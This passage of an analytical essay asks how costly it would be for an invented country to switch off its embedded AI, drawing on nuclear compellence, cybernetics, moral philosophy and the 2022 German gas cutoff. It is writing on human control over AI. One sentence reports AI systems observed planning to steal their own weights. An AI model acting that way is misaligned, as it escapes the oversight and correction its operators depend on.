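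Other scholars read the evidence differently. Good Authority's *Why nuclear superiority matters for compellence* reports a study of the same data that found the nuclear balance fundamental to whether these threats work. It also notes that non-nuclear states have succeeded in 16 of 69 attempts since 1945, or 23 percent, compared with 20 percent for nuclear states. This comparison is fairer because it leaves out the years before nuclear weapons existed, and it removes most of the apparent disadvantage of nuclear states. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, find that nuclear compellence succeeds about 30 percent of the time, mostly under conditions their theory predicts.

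Sechser and Fuhrmann counted 19 explicit nuclear threats and found that 10 succeeded, a higher rate than for compellent threats in general, according to a review from the Center for Security Policy Studies (2017). That may be because leaders make such threats mostly when the stakes are very high, which also makes the threats easier to believe, but it is hard to tell from only 19 cases.

None of these figures covers deterrence, in which a state tries to prevent an action that nobody has taken yet. Sechser and Fuhrmann accept that nuclear weapons may be useful for this. Schelling explained that deterrence is easier than compellence because a state can deter by waiting for the other side to move, but has to act first to compel a change. Most tolerated harm is already happening. The fault is in the system and the clerks have gone, so the government would have to compel a change, and costly threats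 have a weaker record of doing that. The general stop might do more to discourage a company from introducing some new and extreme danger.

Deterrence also creates a difficulty for the cost-weighing rule. Once a nuclear attack has destroyed a country's cities, retaliation can't bring them back, so q is close to zero and under the rule a leader would never retaliate. Yet governments have generally taken the threat of retaliation seriously, and an attacker can't rule out that a leader would retaliate out of rage or confusion. Pauly and McDermott, in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, argue that human emotions can introduce chance into bargaining in ways that contradict rational calculations of cost and benefit. A company might likewise hesitate to enrage ministers, in case they order a general stop that makes no economic sense.

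The nuclear record therefore suggests that a power is a weak tool for changing what others are already doing if using it would badly harm its holder. Such a power still gives some influence, and how much depends on the stakes and on what the other side believes.

### Nobody to threaten

A threat also needs somebody to receive it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists what deterrence requires in a dispute between states over AI. Red lines must be clear and others must be able to monitor them. The state making the threat must be able and willing to carry it out, the threat must be large enough, and the party being deterred must respond to costs and benefits as expected. Hendrycks and colleagues propose "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which states discourage one another from bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the projects involved. Each threat is directed at a government,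 which can understand it and call off the project. They also suggest placing AI infrastructure far from cities, which would make a physical attack less destructive and so easier to threaten.

The invented country's AI as a whole has no such planner, but each of its twenty suppliers has owners who would respond to a threat. They would believe the threat because stopping one supplier would do the country little harm. If one company's AI breaks a rule, the government can deter its owners quite easily.

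The general stop is much less useful against harm that all twenty companies cause together. Suppose each company's AI does 1 point of harm, and the government threatens a general stop unless the total falls from 20 to 10. A company that removes its own share only brings the total to 19. Unless nine others do the same, the stop happens anyway and its effort is wasted. So each owner may sensibly wait for the others to act, even if all of them believe and fear the threat.

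The government can get round this by giving each company its own limit, which turns one large threat into twenty small ones. This works if each part of the harm can be traced to a source. It fails if the harm comes from the way the systems interact, as when the banks' AI systems all sell the same assets in reaction to each other, without any company crossing a red line. A city can deter speeding but not a traffic jam, because nobody decides to cause one. Nobody controls the gradual loss of skills and fallbacks either, so even a perfectly credible threat would have nobody to deter. For a similar reason, Schelling advised threatening only a risk of war when an opponent might not control its own agents, because the threat could affect only what the opponent still controlled.

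An AI system might respond to threats if it could understand them and plan around them. Software that forecasts demand for drugs can't, and threatening one capable system would not change what the others do. The government could give itself someone to threaten by making an industry body liable for the total harm, but the body would need the power to change its members' behavior. The body would then be steering the AI with smaller tools of its own, and the threat of a general stop would only give it a reason to use them.

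### One response to many faults

Even a stop that was easy to use might be a poor way to steer, because it is only one action. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), Ashby imagined a game in which one player, D, picks a disturbance and the other, R, sees it and picks a response. The two choices together determine the outcome. R wants the same good outcome every time, as a thermostat is meant to keep a room at the same temperature in any weather. Ashby assumed that if R's response stays the same, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Under his law of requisite variety, which he summed up as "only variety can destroy variety", R can't reduce the number of different outcomes below the number of possible disturbances divided by the number of responses. If there are eight disturbances, one response leaves eight outcomes, two leave at least four, and R needs at least eight to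 be sure of a single outcome.

The general stop breaks Ashby's assumption because it has the same result whatever the fault. So having only one stop for eight kinds of fault doesn't by itself mean that a government can't control the outcome. The next table shows the stop's result for three faults.

| Fault | Leave AI on | General stop | Repair payments AI | Repair grid AI | Repair hospital AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
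| Payments | late wages | AI off | normal service | late wages | late wages |
| Grid | blackouts | AI off | blackouts | normal service | blackouts |
| Hospitals | drug shortages | AI off | drug shortages | drug shortages | normal service |

If the government wants all AI off, the stop gives it complete control with a single response. If it wants normal service, the first two columns don't help, because that outcome doesn't appear in them. Ashby gives a similar table in which R can always reach one target but can never reach another. To restore normal service after any of the three faults, the government needs all three repairs. The rule of one response per disturbance therefore applies only when each disturbance needs a different remedy, as it does here.

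Some defences deal with many disturbances at once. Ashby's example is a tortoise's shell, which reduces all sorts of blows and bites to almost nothing, and he contrasts it with a fencer who has to meet each thrust with the right parry. A hospital that can work on paper has a similar defence, because its patients are fairly safe whichever fault the AI develops. So a fallback can both lower K and make up for a lack of precise repairs.

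Responses must also come often enough. Chin and colleagues say that a thermostat that can measure the temperature only once a year lacks "temporal variety", however powerful its heater. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) applies Ashby's law to a single audit of AI agents and concludes that the audit alone is the wrong kind of oversight, because it happens once while the agents keep producing new behaviour. A general stop that the country can use only once in a generation has the same weakness, because the AI may develop a new fault the week after it is switched back on.

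Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls the law of requisite variety a limited tautology and warns that engineers who rely on it may miss other ways to design a controller. Ashby himself said that the law does not depend on experiment, since it concerns which arrangements of a table are possible. A government can't learn from the law which of its responses work against which faults, so someone has to find that out separately.

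Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* offers a counterexample to the simplest reading of the law. A bacterium looking for food has only two actions, making more random movements or making fewer, yet it copes with a complicated environment because each movement takes very little effort. It moves more when conditions are bad and less when they improve.

A government that could stop the AI cheaply could steer it in the same way, by switching it off, trying a repair, switching it back on and repeating this until the fault was gone. If each repair had a one-in-ten chance of working, the government would need ten stops on average. Those ten stops would cost 1 percent of a year's output if each cost 0.1 percent, but two and a half years' output if each cost 25 percent.

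## Whether mass harm removes control or only the right to use it

In the invented country, one AI system trades shares for investment funds and another runs the hospitals. The government has a working off switch for each. Suppose that using either switch would reduce output by 2 percent, but that thousands of investors would lose their savings if the trading AI stopped, and 1,000 patients would die if the hospital AI stopped.

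The government would need a much better reason to stop the hospital AI. It is less clear whether the government has less control over that system, or just as much control but less right to use it. A police officer has as much control over her pistol in a crowded station as on a firing range, though she could almost never justify firing it in the station.

### What a decent minister could not do

People who know the health minister might say that she "couldn't" let 1,000 patients die to correct some billing errors. The philosopher Bernard Williams, in *Moral Incapacity* (1993), examined remarks of this kind. Williams was not interested in people who are incapable of morality, but in incapacities that are "themselves an expression of the moral life", which we usually mention to a person's credit. They suggest an argument that deaths limit control:

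1. An option is open to people only if they can bring themselves to take it.
2. Decent people cannot bring themselves to cause mass deaths.
3. So a stop that would cause mass deaths is not open to decent people.
4. Control consists of open options, so such a stop gives decent people no control.

The argument treats the two shutdowns differently, as we wanted. A decent minister might hate to ruin investors, but she could do it.

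Williams distinguishes moral from psychological incapacity by the role of deliberation. A man terrified of heights may decide to climb a ladder and then freeze, whereas the minister thinks about the stop and concludes that she can't order it. *Moral incapacity and deliberation* (1999) examines whether Martin Luther had a genuine incapacity of this kind when he claimed that he could do no other, and considers what happens when two such incapacities conflict. Such conflicts are likely with off switches. If the hospital AI will kill 20,000 people unless someone stops it, the minister may be unable to bring herself either to kill 1,000 patients by stopping it or to let 20,000 people die. She will do one or the other, so she was able to do at least one of the things she concluded she couldn't.

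The paper's answer is that moral incapacities hold only if other things are equal. This is sensible, but it weakens the argument about control. A minister who could not order the stop over billing errors could order it to prevent a massacre, so her incapacity depends on the harm at stake, much like the moving limit on the threshold view.

Harry Frankfurt's work suggests a stricter kind of refusal. In *Taking Ourselves Seriously* (2005), he imagines a father who suddenly feels a desire to kill his beloved son. Some philosophers would say the desire gives the father a weak reason to do it, which much stronger reasons outweigh. Frankfurt thinks it gives him no reason at all, because the father disowns the desire and gives it no place among his priorities. A minister might likewise refuse to weigh 1,000 deaths against any benefits. Frankfurt has also called an action "unthinkable" for people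 who can't bring themselves to do it even though they have a reason and are well placed to act.

The father's case helps the argument less than it seems to. He does whatever he can to keep himself from acting on the desire, which he wouldn't need to do if he were unable to act on it. Frankfurt also holds that when we accept a motive as our own, we are active rather than passive in following it. If the minister leaves the AI running out of compassion she fully endorses, then her own will is keeping it running, and her situation is quite unlike that of a driver whose brakes have failed.

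### Trying and not giving up

David Estlund (2011) argues in *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy* that people aren't necessarily unable to do what they can't bring themselves to do. His test of ability is whether a person would usually succeed if she were "to try and not give up". You aren't able to draw the jack of hearts from a shuffled pack in this sense, because you would usually fail if you tried, even though you might draw it by luck.

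Estlund's main example is Bill, who dumps his household rubbish by the road. Bill is so selfish that he can't fully will himself to take it to the dump, though he has no phobia or compulsion. If his selfishness made him unable to do it, and nobody has a duty to do what they are unable to do, Bill would have no duty to stop dumping. Estlund thinks this conclusion is plainly wrong, and would still be wrong if everybody else were as selfish as Bill.

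Bill's motive is bad and the minister's is good, so his example doesn't settle her case. But a similar argument works when the stop is clearly justified. Suppose the country's AI is about to kill a million people, and the general stop would save them all but kill 5,000 others. If the minister's horror at killing 5,000 people made her unable to order the stop, she would have no duty to save the million. Most of us would say that she could have saved them and failed to, even if we sympathised with her.

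Estlund's view allows for this sympathy. He imagines someone who could save lives by crossing a glass bridge thousands of feet above a canyon, but who is too frightened to step onto it. The fear may excuse the failure to cross without removing the duty. Whether it is an excuse depends on the motives behind it, since a person who could cross to save a cat but not a human being would have a poor one. A minister who could order a stop that killed patients in the provinces, but never one that killed patients in the capital, would also have a poor excuse.

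Ministers who would lose their nerve on the fourth day of a month-long stop seemed earlier to lack the power to complete it, because their attempt would fail. Under Estlund's definition, which includes the words "and not give up", they have that power, because they would succeed if they persisted. Technicians who refuse an order are a different problem, since a government can persist and still fail if nobody obeys. But the technicians are able to pull the switch, so their refusal does not show that the society is unable to stop its AI, even if its government is.

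A critic could object that the definition assumes away what goes wrong. By Estlund's definition, most people could hold a hand in a candle flame for a minute, because they would succeed if they didn't give up, but that seems a strange thing to say about them. Estlund avoids some cases like this by setting aside phobias, addictions and compulsions. David Wiens has argued that limits on people's motivation can restrict what justice demands of them. Estlund defended his view in *Reply to Wiens* (2015), and Wiens responded in *Rejoinder to Estlund* (2016), continuing the dispute about what ability is. Nicholas Southwood thinks that Estlund's objection fails but that its failure points to another way of resisting the same opponents.

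The definition is therefore contested. Its critics still need a way to tell a minister who is unable to give the order from one who firmly refuses, and ministers who refuse have an interest in claiming they are unable.

### Two rulers with the same switch

Imagine two countries with identical AI systems and general stops. In each, the stop would reduce a year's output by 25 percent and kill 5,000 people. One country's ruler is decent and would cause those deaths only to prevent a far larger number. The other's is ruthless and indifferent to them. Both countries discover a fault that will destroy 40 percent of a year's output, without killing anyone, unless the AI is stopped. The decent ruler leaves the AI running. The ruthless ruler orders the stop, which saves a net 15 percent of a year's output and kills 5,000 people.

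If an option isn't open to people who can't bring themselves to take it, the ruthless ruler has more control. Chin and colleagues' "effective variety", which counts only the responses a controller would use, gives the same result. This view has some merit, because the fault ends only in the ruthless ruler's country and a supplier would take that ruler's threats more seriously. Anyone predicting whether a fault will be corrected needs to know who is in office.

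But then a country could gain control over its AI by replacing a decent ruler with one indifferent to mass harm, without changing any machines or training any staff. That seems wrong, because the decent ruler could give the same order to the same technicians with the same result. Cohen might say that she is forced to keep the AI running because she has no acceptable alternative, but that would not show that she is unable to stop it.

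The graded account describes the difference between the rulers better. Both face the same schedule of costs, 25 percent of output and 5,000 lives, but the ruthless ruler has a bigger budget because he will accept more deaths. Measured by that schedule, they have the same amount of control. Any budget used to compare them should depend on the harms that people want to be able to stop, not on how willing a ruler is to kill.

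A third ruler would sacrifice patients without hesitation but can't bear to ruin investors, because most of his friends are investors. If a horror of killing reduces the decent ruler's control, then a horror of ruining investors must reduce the third ruler's. The argument from incapacity therefore makes control depend on whatever the ruler finds unbearable, and gives deaths no special importance.

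The one exception is when the decent ruler would refuse to order the stop even to save a million people. Her country then has no usable response to that danger while she is in office, just as if the switch had jammed. Whether the country can stop its AI depends on how quickly it can put someone else in charge. It still can if a deputy can take over in an hour, but an election in three years may come too late.

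The deaths matter a great deal to the right to use the stop, perhaps more than a simple comparison of numbers suggests. If the stop has an 80 percent chance of working, a ruler who only counted lives would order it to prevent any harm above 6,250 deaths. Many people would want a much larger margin. They think a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five others, and they may feel similarly about a government that kills hospital patients to protect people elsewhere. Others would reply that withdrawing a service is more like letting patients die. Either way, a ruler can lose the right to use the stop while the switch still works and using it would still be expected to save more lives than it took.

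If the threshold is set by the losses people could *reasonably* accept, then deciding whether someone has control requires this moral judgement. The stop that ruins investors could then count as control while the hospital stop does not, but supporters of this version of the threshold view would first have to agree about the ethics of killing.

### The moral cost of getting there

Political philosophers face a related problem when a reform is possible but the transition to it would be terrible. In *Political Feasibility*, Gilabert and Lawford-Smith start from the idea that something is feasible if we could bring it about. Under their binary test, an outcome is infeasible if it conflicts with a hard constraint, such as a law of physics. Under their scalar test, an outcome is more feasible if people are more likely to achieve it given softer constraints, such as economic conditions or local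 customs.

The general stop in the invented country passes the binary test. Because it is certain to work, it also gets the highest possible score on the scalar test, if that test measures how likely people are to succeed once they try. The 5,000 deaths make the stop less feasible only if they make success less likely, for example by leading technicians to disobey. The scalar test has the same gap as Dahl's measure of power.

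Juha Räikkä (1998) fills the gap by counting the moral costs of change when judging feasibility. On this approach, a just society is not a feasible goal if people could reach it only through a massacre, even one that would succeed. The approach resembles the threshold view and shares its main difficulty, because somebody has to say which moral costs are too high. Geoffrey Brennan and Southwood instead require a reasonable chance of success if people try, but what counts as reasonable depends on the alternatives. Jumping from a third-floor window may be reasonable if the building is on fire and absurd if you are late for a bus, though your chance of surviving is the same. Daniel Guillery argues against all binary definitions of feasibility, including Räikkä's and Gilabert and Lawford-Smith's.

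For someone deciding whether to adopt embedded AI, it also matters whether ministers *will* use the stop. Estlund discusses Professor Procrastinate, an example from the philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter. The professor ought to accept a book review and write it, but if he accepts, he will never write it. Jackson and Pargetter conclude that he ought not to accept. Estlund takes no side on that, but argues that a duty to accept *and* write does not by itself imply a duty to accept.

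The same logic applies to a government that ought to put AI in its hospitals and switch it off if it becomes dangerous. If ministers will never switch it off, it doesn't follow that they should install it, and doing so might be a serious mistake even though they are fully able to do both. So a regulator who approves embedded AI should not count the off switch as a safeguard just because ministers could use it. When something goes wrong, however, their ability to use it still affects how much we blame them. Estlund (2020) makes a similar distinction in *Precis of Utopophobia*. He defends standards of justice that societies may never meet, but not practical proposals that ignore how people tend to behave.

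### Who pays

K includes everyone's losses, but those losses don't fall equally on the people who have to act. A stop that does little harm to a country as a whole may ruin the firm, official or voter whose cooperation it needs.

If the invented country's output is $1 trillion a year, a supplier stop costs it $1 billion. The supplier might lose $20 billion in sales, most of which go to its competitors. If only the supplier can operate the switch, it will tolerate far more harm before using it than the country should. *If Anyone Builds It* complains that AI companies have behaved in roughly this way, finding reasons to dismiss each incident in which they observed an AI planning to steal its own weights, the files that make up a model. A minister might hesitate for a similar reason if a stop would close the largest employer in her constituency, and voters in a small town might oppose one that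 closed their only hospital, even if it made the rest of the country much safer.

A ruler with his own generators and doctors might instead order a general stop far too readily, because he would lose very little. This is a good reason to count everybody's losses in K. If we counted only the ruler's, the country's control over its AI would increase whenever he protected himself better, even if a stop would harm everyone else just as much.

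Money can correct some of these mismatches. The government could compensate the supplier for its lost sales and recover most of the bill by taxing the competitors that gained from them. The net cost to the country would still be about $1 billion, but the supplier would no longer have a reason to resist. Nobody can compensate patients who have died, and this difference between material and moral cost does not depend on anybody's character. A government can move a financial loss from one group to another after a stop, but it must prevent deaths beforehand, for instance by keeping staff who can run a ward without AI.

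### The prison and the tax code

In "The Market as Prison" (1982), the political scientist Charles Lindblom described harms that no ruler chooses. As Farrelly (2007) summarises the argument in *Lindblom on The Market As Prison*, many market reforms bring automatic punishment in the form of unemployment or a sluggish economy. If a government doubled the minimum wage overnight, firms might dismiss workers and move their money abroad. Governments can't command businesses to invest or hire, so they have to induce them. The market therefore represses change, though it doesn't stop it entirely.

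This can happen without a conspiracy against the government, because each firm does what is best for itself. Removing embedded AI could bring punishment in the same way, because payments would stop and hospital wards would close even if nobody objected to the policy. These punishments would fall on decent and ruthless rulers alike, since they come from how the economy works rather than from who holds office.

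*Structural Dependence of the State on Capital* (Przeworski and Wallerstein, 1988) finds, using a formal model, that governments can in a static sense steer an economy against the wishes of those who own its productive wealth. With the right taxes and transfers in place, almost any division of consumption between workers and owners is compatible with continued private investment.

An example with invented numbers shows why the choice of tax can matter so much. A company has $100 million in profit. It can pay the money to its owners now, or invest it and pay them $108 million next year. The owners prefer to invest only if they gain at least 5 percent. If the government taxes the $8 million gain at 50 percent, they gain only 4 percent, so they don't invest.

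Now suppose the government instead taxes whatever the company pays out, also at 50 percent, and leaves invested profit alone. If the owners take the money now, they keep $50 million. If they invest, they keep $54 million next year, which is 8 percent more, so they invest. More generally, if t₁ is the tax rate this year and t₂ is the rate next year, investing multiplies what the owners keep by

1.08 × (1 − t₂)/(1 − t₁)

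When the two rates are equal, they cancel out. The government can take a large share of what owners receive without giving them any reason to invest less.

The formula also shows that the punishment returns when owners expect a tax increase. If there is no tax this year and everybody expects a 50 percent tax next year, the multiplier is 0.54. The owners can keep $100 million now or $54 million later, so they take the money out. In Przeworski and Wallerstein's model, too, some policies reduce investment while people are waiting for them but not once they are in place. Wallerstein and Przeworski (1995), in *Capital Taxation with Open Borders*, extended the analysis to countries whose investors can move their money abroad, and concluded that this mobility further constrains taxes on income from capital only when investors expect taxes to rise.

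These results come from models, and a real government may not be able to pass the right tax or keep investors from anticipating it. But they show that we can't call a goal too harmful to pursue without saying how anyone would pursue it, because the harm depends on the method. The 1,000 deaths in the invented country would result from switching off the hospital AI overnight. If the government removed it one ward at a time over two years, after training staff to take over each ward, perhaps nobody would die. K would then be much lower, even though the goal was the same.

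The waiting period would need as much care as it does with a tax. A supplier that knows it will lose the hospitals in two years may move its best engineers to other work, and the AI could get worse while patients still depend on it. The government could pay the supplier to maintain the system until the last ward has changed over. Advance notice can also help if it prompts hospitals to hire and train people early. These measures would not help with a fault that will kill patients next week, because only the overnight stop is fast enough.

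## Estimating what a shutdown would cost

We chose the costs of the three stops in the invented country, which were 0.1, 2 and 25 percent of a year's output. A real government would have to estimate K, and it might start with what the country spends on AI. If that spending were 4 percent of output, the government might naturally guess that switching everything off would cost about 4 percent too.

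### Why the bill is a poor guide

The guess has some support for small changes. The economist Charles Hulten proved in 1978 that, in an economy with efficient markets, a small fall in one industry's productivity reduces total output by the size of the fall multiplied by the industry's sales as a share of output. If an industry with sales worth 4 percent of output becomes 1 percent less productive, total output falls by 0.04 percent, whether the industry produces electricity or chewing gum.

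Prices reflect the value of the last unit that people buy. A hospital buys AI until another hour of it is worth no more than its price, so the price shows roughly what the hospital would lose by having one hour less, not what it would lose by having none. The hospital might use the last hour to draft a newsletter and the first hours to track which patient needs which drug. A general stop would take away the first hours too, so K includes their value.

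Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, extended Hulten's theorem to large shocks and found that the loss then also depends on how easily firms can replace one input with another and on how industries supply one another. Oil is their best-known example. A 2017 post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, *In Understanding Business Fluctuations Not all GDP is Equal*, points out that sharp rises in the oil price came before almost all US recessions and seemed to matter more than the size of the oil sector would suggest.

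When people can't easily do without something, its price jumps as it becomes scarce, and they spend a larger share of their income on it. A better estimate of the loss therefore uses the average of the shares before and after the shock:

loss ≈ ½ × (share before + share after) × cut in supply

A chart in NBER's *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy* shows that oil's share rose from about 2 percent in 1970 to about 7.5 percent at the end of the decade. An estimate based on the average of those two shares, 4.75 percent, is more than twice as large as one based on the 1970 share. Baqaee and Farhi's full calculation almost triples the estimated effect of the 1970s oil shocks on world output.

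### Cutting an input by half

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily firms can replace one input with another. If it is 1, a 10 percent rise in an input's relative price leads firms to use about 10 percent less of it relative to other inputs. If it is 0.1, they use only about 1 percent less. If it is 0, they need the inputs in fixed proportions, as a car needs four wheels.

If the elasticity is the same at every level of use, and the supply of all other inputs stays the same, then

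Y/Y₀ = [s × g^((σ−1)/σ) + 1 − s]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here Y/Y₀ is the fraction of output that remains, s is the input's initial share of spending, g is the fraction of the input that remains, and σ is the elasticity. The formula becomes g^s when σ is 1 and g when σ is 0.

Suppose AI has a 4 percent share and the country loses half its AI. If σ is 0.5, the first exponent is −1, so the sum in the brackets is 0.04 × 2 + 0.96, or 1.04. The second exponent is also −1, so output falls to 1/1.04 of its original level, a loss of 3.8 percent. The next table shows the losses for other elasticities and for a cut of only a tenth.

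| Elasticity | Output lost if AI is cut by a tenth | Rise in AI's relative price after that cut | Output lost if AI is cut by half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 percent | 11 percent | 2.7 percent |
| 0.5 | 0.4 percent | 23 percent | 3.8 percent |
| 0.2 | 0.5 percent | 69 percent | 11 percent |
| 0.1 | 0.7 percent | 187 percent | 29 percent |
| 0 | 10 percent | no limit | 50 percent |

A country with the same 4 percent bill could therefore lose less than 3 percent of its output or half of it if the government switched off half of its AI. A small trial would reveal little about which is more likely. If the government switched off a tenth of the country's AI, output would fall by 0.4 percent at an elasticity of 1 and by 0.7 percent at 0.1, and statisticians might not notice the difference. But switching off half would reduce output more than ten times as much at 0.1 as at 1.

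The government could learn far more from the price, which would rise by about a tenth in one case and almost triple in the other. Many organisations buy AI on fixed-price contracts, but officials could still ask how much a hospital would pay to get its AI back during an interruption.

Under the formula, removing the input entirely reduces output to zero at any elasticity of 1 or below, however small the input's initial share. At an elasticity of 2, it reduces output by only 7.8 percent. The zero is unrealistic, because countries produced plenty before they had AI. The calculation leaves out their ability to fall back on production without it.

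A fallback can be much worse than the AI and still prevent most of the damage from a shutdown. Suppose the elasticity is 0.2 and the government switches off all AI. If clerks and nurses working on paper can replace 20 percent of what the AI did, the country loses 56 percent of its output. The loss falls to 11 percent if they can replace 50 percent, and to 1.4 percent if they can replace 80 percent.

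### The German gas debate

Germany had to estimate a loss of this kind quickly. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Germany was getting about 55 percent of its gas from Russia. An embargo would have reduced the money Russia had for the war, but many in German industry and government thought it would ruin Germany's economy.

Less than two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues forecast in *What if?* (2022) that stopping Russian energy imports would reduce German output by 0.5 to 3 percent. They thought Germany could buy oil and coal elsewhere but would still lose about half its gas. Power stations could save almost 20 percent of the country's gas by burning coal instead, leaving a shortfall of 30 percent for everyone else.

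Their most pessimistic calculation used an elasticity of 0.1. With gas at 1 percent of spending and a cut of 30 percent, the formula above gives a loss of 2.3 percent, which matches their figure. They rounded it up to 3 percent to allow for effects they had left out. If substitution had been impossible, the same cut would have caused a loss of 30 percent.

The chief executive of BASF, the world's largest chemical producer, asked, "Do we knowingly want to destroy our entire economy?" Chancellor Olaf Scholz said on television that it was irresponsible to rely on mathematical models that didn't work. Studies paid for by trade unions and business associations predicted losses of 6 to 12 percent or slightly more, and the head of an industry-funded institute warned of up to three million more unemployed. The government decided against a gas embargo.

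The spending formula gives a rough check on these predictions. It counts a 30 percent cut as 0.357 because economists use natural logarithms for large changes. If gas rose from 1.2 to 4.8 percent of national spending, its average share would be 3 percent and the loss about 1.1 percent. Even if gas rose to 20 percent of spending, the loss would be only 3.8 percent. For a loss of 12 percent, gas would have to rise to about two-thirds of spending. The formula leaves out losses from unemployment and bankruptcies, so the higher predictions could still be right, but anyone making them had to explain where the rest of the loss would come from.

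Russia itself then cut off the gas, partly in June 2022 and completely at the end of August. Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023) examined the effects in *The Power of Substitution*. German gas use fell by about 20 percent, but output still grew by almost 2 percent over 2022 as a whole. It shrank by 0.4 percent in the last quarter and then stagnated. Gas briefly rose from about 1 percent of total national spending to about 4 percent, much as in the 1.1 percent calculation.

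Production fell by nearly 20 percent in energy-intensive industries but only slightly in others. Many people had feared that the damage would cascade, with less gas leading to less glass, then fewer bottles, then less medicine. BASF made much less ammonia in Germany and imported it from its plants abroad instead.

These results don't measure K directly, because Germany might have grown faster with Russian gas. But as Moll and colleagues point out, output barely changed over the period, so a loss of 12 percent would mean that the economy would have grown by about 12 percent with the gas, which is absurd. We can rule out ruin much more confidently than we can tell a loss of 1 percent from a loss of 3 percent.

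Moll and Schularick were also evaluating a forecast they had helped write. In a comment printed with their paper, the economist James Hamilton agreed that the forecast was largely correct but objected that the simple formula assumes workers and machines stay fully employed, which rules out a recession. In earlier oil shocks, people who paid more for petrol bought fewer cars, and car workers lost their jobs. Such a formula could easily miss similar losses after an AI shutdown.

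### Would AI be as easy to replace?

Germany lost Russian gas equal to 41 percent of its normal use, but extra gas from other countries, such as Norway and the United States, replaced 33 of those 41 percentage points. Hamilton thought the outcome was mild mainly because Germany did not have to adjust alone. Its neighbours also used less gas, and Germany passed less on to them.

Government policy also helped. The state gave each household a credit based on its past gas use. The credit did not shrink when a household used less, so people still saved the full market price of every unit they did without. Weather accounted for less than 13 percent of the gas that Germans saved in 2022.

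A supplier stop in the invented country would be much like this, because customers could move to other AI companies. A general stop would remove all suppliers at once. A country that stopped alone could still import goods made abroad with AI, but it couldn't import a nurse's decision about a patient or the minute-by-minute running of its grid. It also couldn't store these in summer for use in winter, as Germany did with gas.

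The size of the cut matters even more. Germans went without a fifth of their gas, whereas a general stop would remove all AI. Moll and colleagues show that a 20 percent cut in gas reduces output by 2.7 percent if the elasticity is 0.05 and gas has a 1 percent share. In the same formula, a 50 percent cut reduces output by 36 percent. An economy can therefore adjust well to a moderate shortage and still collapse in a severe one.

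AI use may also be more widespread than heavy energy use. Energy-intensive industries account for only about 16 percent of German industrial production, so the rest could carry on while they shrank. If every sector used AI for essential work, fewer could compensate for the losses in others. But many organisations have adopted AI so recently that their staff still remember how they worked before, and some use it for tasks that could wait.

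The German debate also shows why expert testimony should be treated with care. Moll and colleagues argue that companies which had bet on Russian gas had an incentive to exaggerate their dependence, and that the government relied too heavily on their advice. But an honest engineer could also overstate a country's dependence. The engineer may be right that a glass furnace can burn only gas, even though the country can buy its glass elsewhere. Similarly, a hospital manager may be right that one ward can't run without AI, although its patients could go to another. But if every ward loses its AI on the same night, the manager's warning is a better guide to the effect on the whole country.

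### Notice, duration and lost skills

K depends on how long a stop lasts and how much output falls each day. The invented country's 25 percent could mean losing half its output for six months, or all of it for three. A stop that cut output by 29 percent for two weeks would reduce the year's output by 1.1 percent. A repair team that works twice as fast can therefore reduce K as much as a fallback that halves the daily loss.

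Advance notice reduces the loss because substitution becomes easier with time. No company can convert a glass furnace from gas to oil overnight, but at least one in Germany did it with more time. If a year's notice raised the elasticity of substitution for AI from 0.1 to 0.5, the loss from cutting AI by half would fall from 29 percent to 3.8 percent, though the harm the cut was meant to stop would continue during that year.

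A government that withdraws AI in stages can begin with the uses that people replace most easily, but it should not assume that later stages will cost as little as the first. At an elasticity of 0.1, removing a tenth of the AI costs 0.7 percent of output. Removing half costs 29 percent if people have not adapted by then, far more than the 3.5 percent you would get by multiplying the first loss by five.

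Staff can't take over from the AI if they have forgotten how to do the work. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, propose an equation for how this happens:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

H is people's skill, on a scale from 0 to 1, and D is the share of the work they delegate to AI. The first term describes learning, which requires practice and goes faster when people already have some skill. The second describes forgetting. The constants α and β set how fast people learn and forget, and ε, normally 0.01, lets them relearn slowly even when they have no skill left.

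The equation implies that even a modest amount of skill is worth keeping. If the government has switched off the AI, so that D is 0, people who start with a skill of 0.3 reach 0.5 in less than a fifth of the time it takes people who start from 0. A shorter recovery means a lower K. Park and colleagues also suggest that manuals, training programmes and apprenticeships can raise ε. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.25 cuts recovery time to about a third.

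In the simulations, people's skill collapses once the AI is good enough. It stays above 0.8 while the AI is less than 80 percent as capable as a human expert, but falls to about 0.59 when the AI reaches 85 percent and to 0.16 at 90 percent. This is the "enrichment paradox", in which a better tool leaves people less able to manage without it. If people must do a fifth of their work unaided, their skill at the 90 percent level rises to 0.31, still less than a third of full skill. Doing two-fifths of the work unaided raises it to 0.53.

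These results come from a model, and they don't show that any country has passed such a point. Park and colleagues took their rates of forgetting from real studies, including one in which students who had used GPT-4 freely scored 17 percent lower on exams without it. But they fitted each rate to a single observed decline, which almost any model of forgetting could have matched. They also compared the model with school mathematics scores in 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, using internet adoption to represent delegation. Scores could have fallen for many other reasons, and AI can't explain the early declines. Park and colleagues call the threshold a hypothesis.

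### What is known about dependence on AI today

There is no established estimate of what it would cost a country to switch off all its AI. The most readily available figures measure other things.

Adoption surveys measure whether people use AI, which doesn't show how much harm a shutdown would do. A bank that drafts its emails with AI and a bank that needs AI to approve every payment would both report using it, but only the second would have to close without it. Measuring hours of use wouldn't solve the problem, because someone might use AI all day for work they could easily do themselves, while a hospital might use it for ten seconds an hour to prevent a fatal mistake.

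Outages are closer to an experiment, since customers lose a service they were relying on. But an estimate of K based on an outage can be too high, because outages come without notice and, if a whole cloud provider fails, customers lose their ordinary software along with their AI. It can also be too low, because outages are usually short and many customers can wait. A bank that delays a million payments by four hours loses very little. If it delayed them for four weeks, some of its customers would go bankrupt, so multiplying the loss from one afternoon by the number of afternoons in a month would give too low an estimate.

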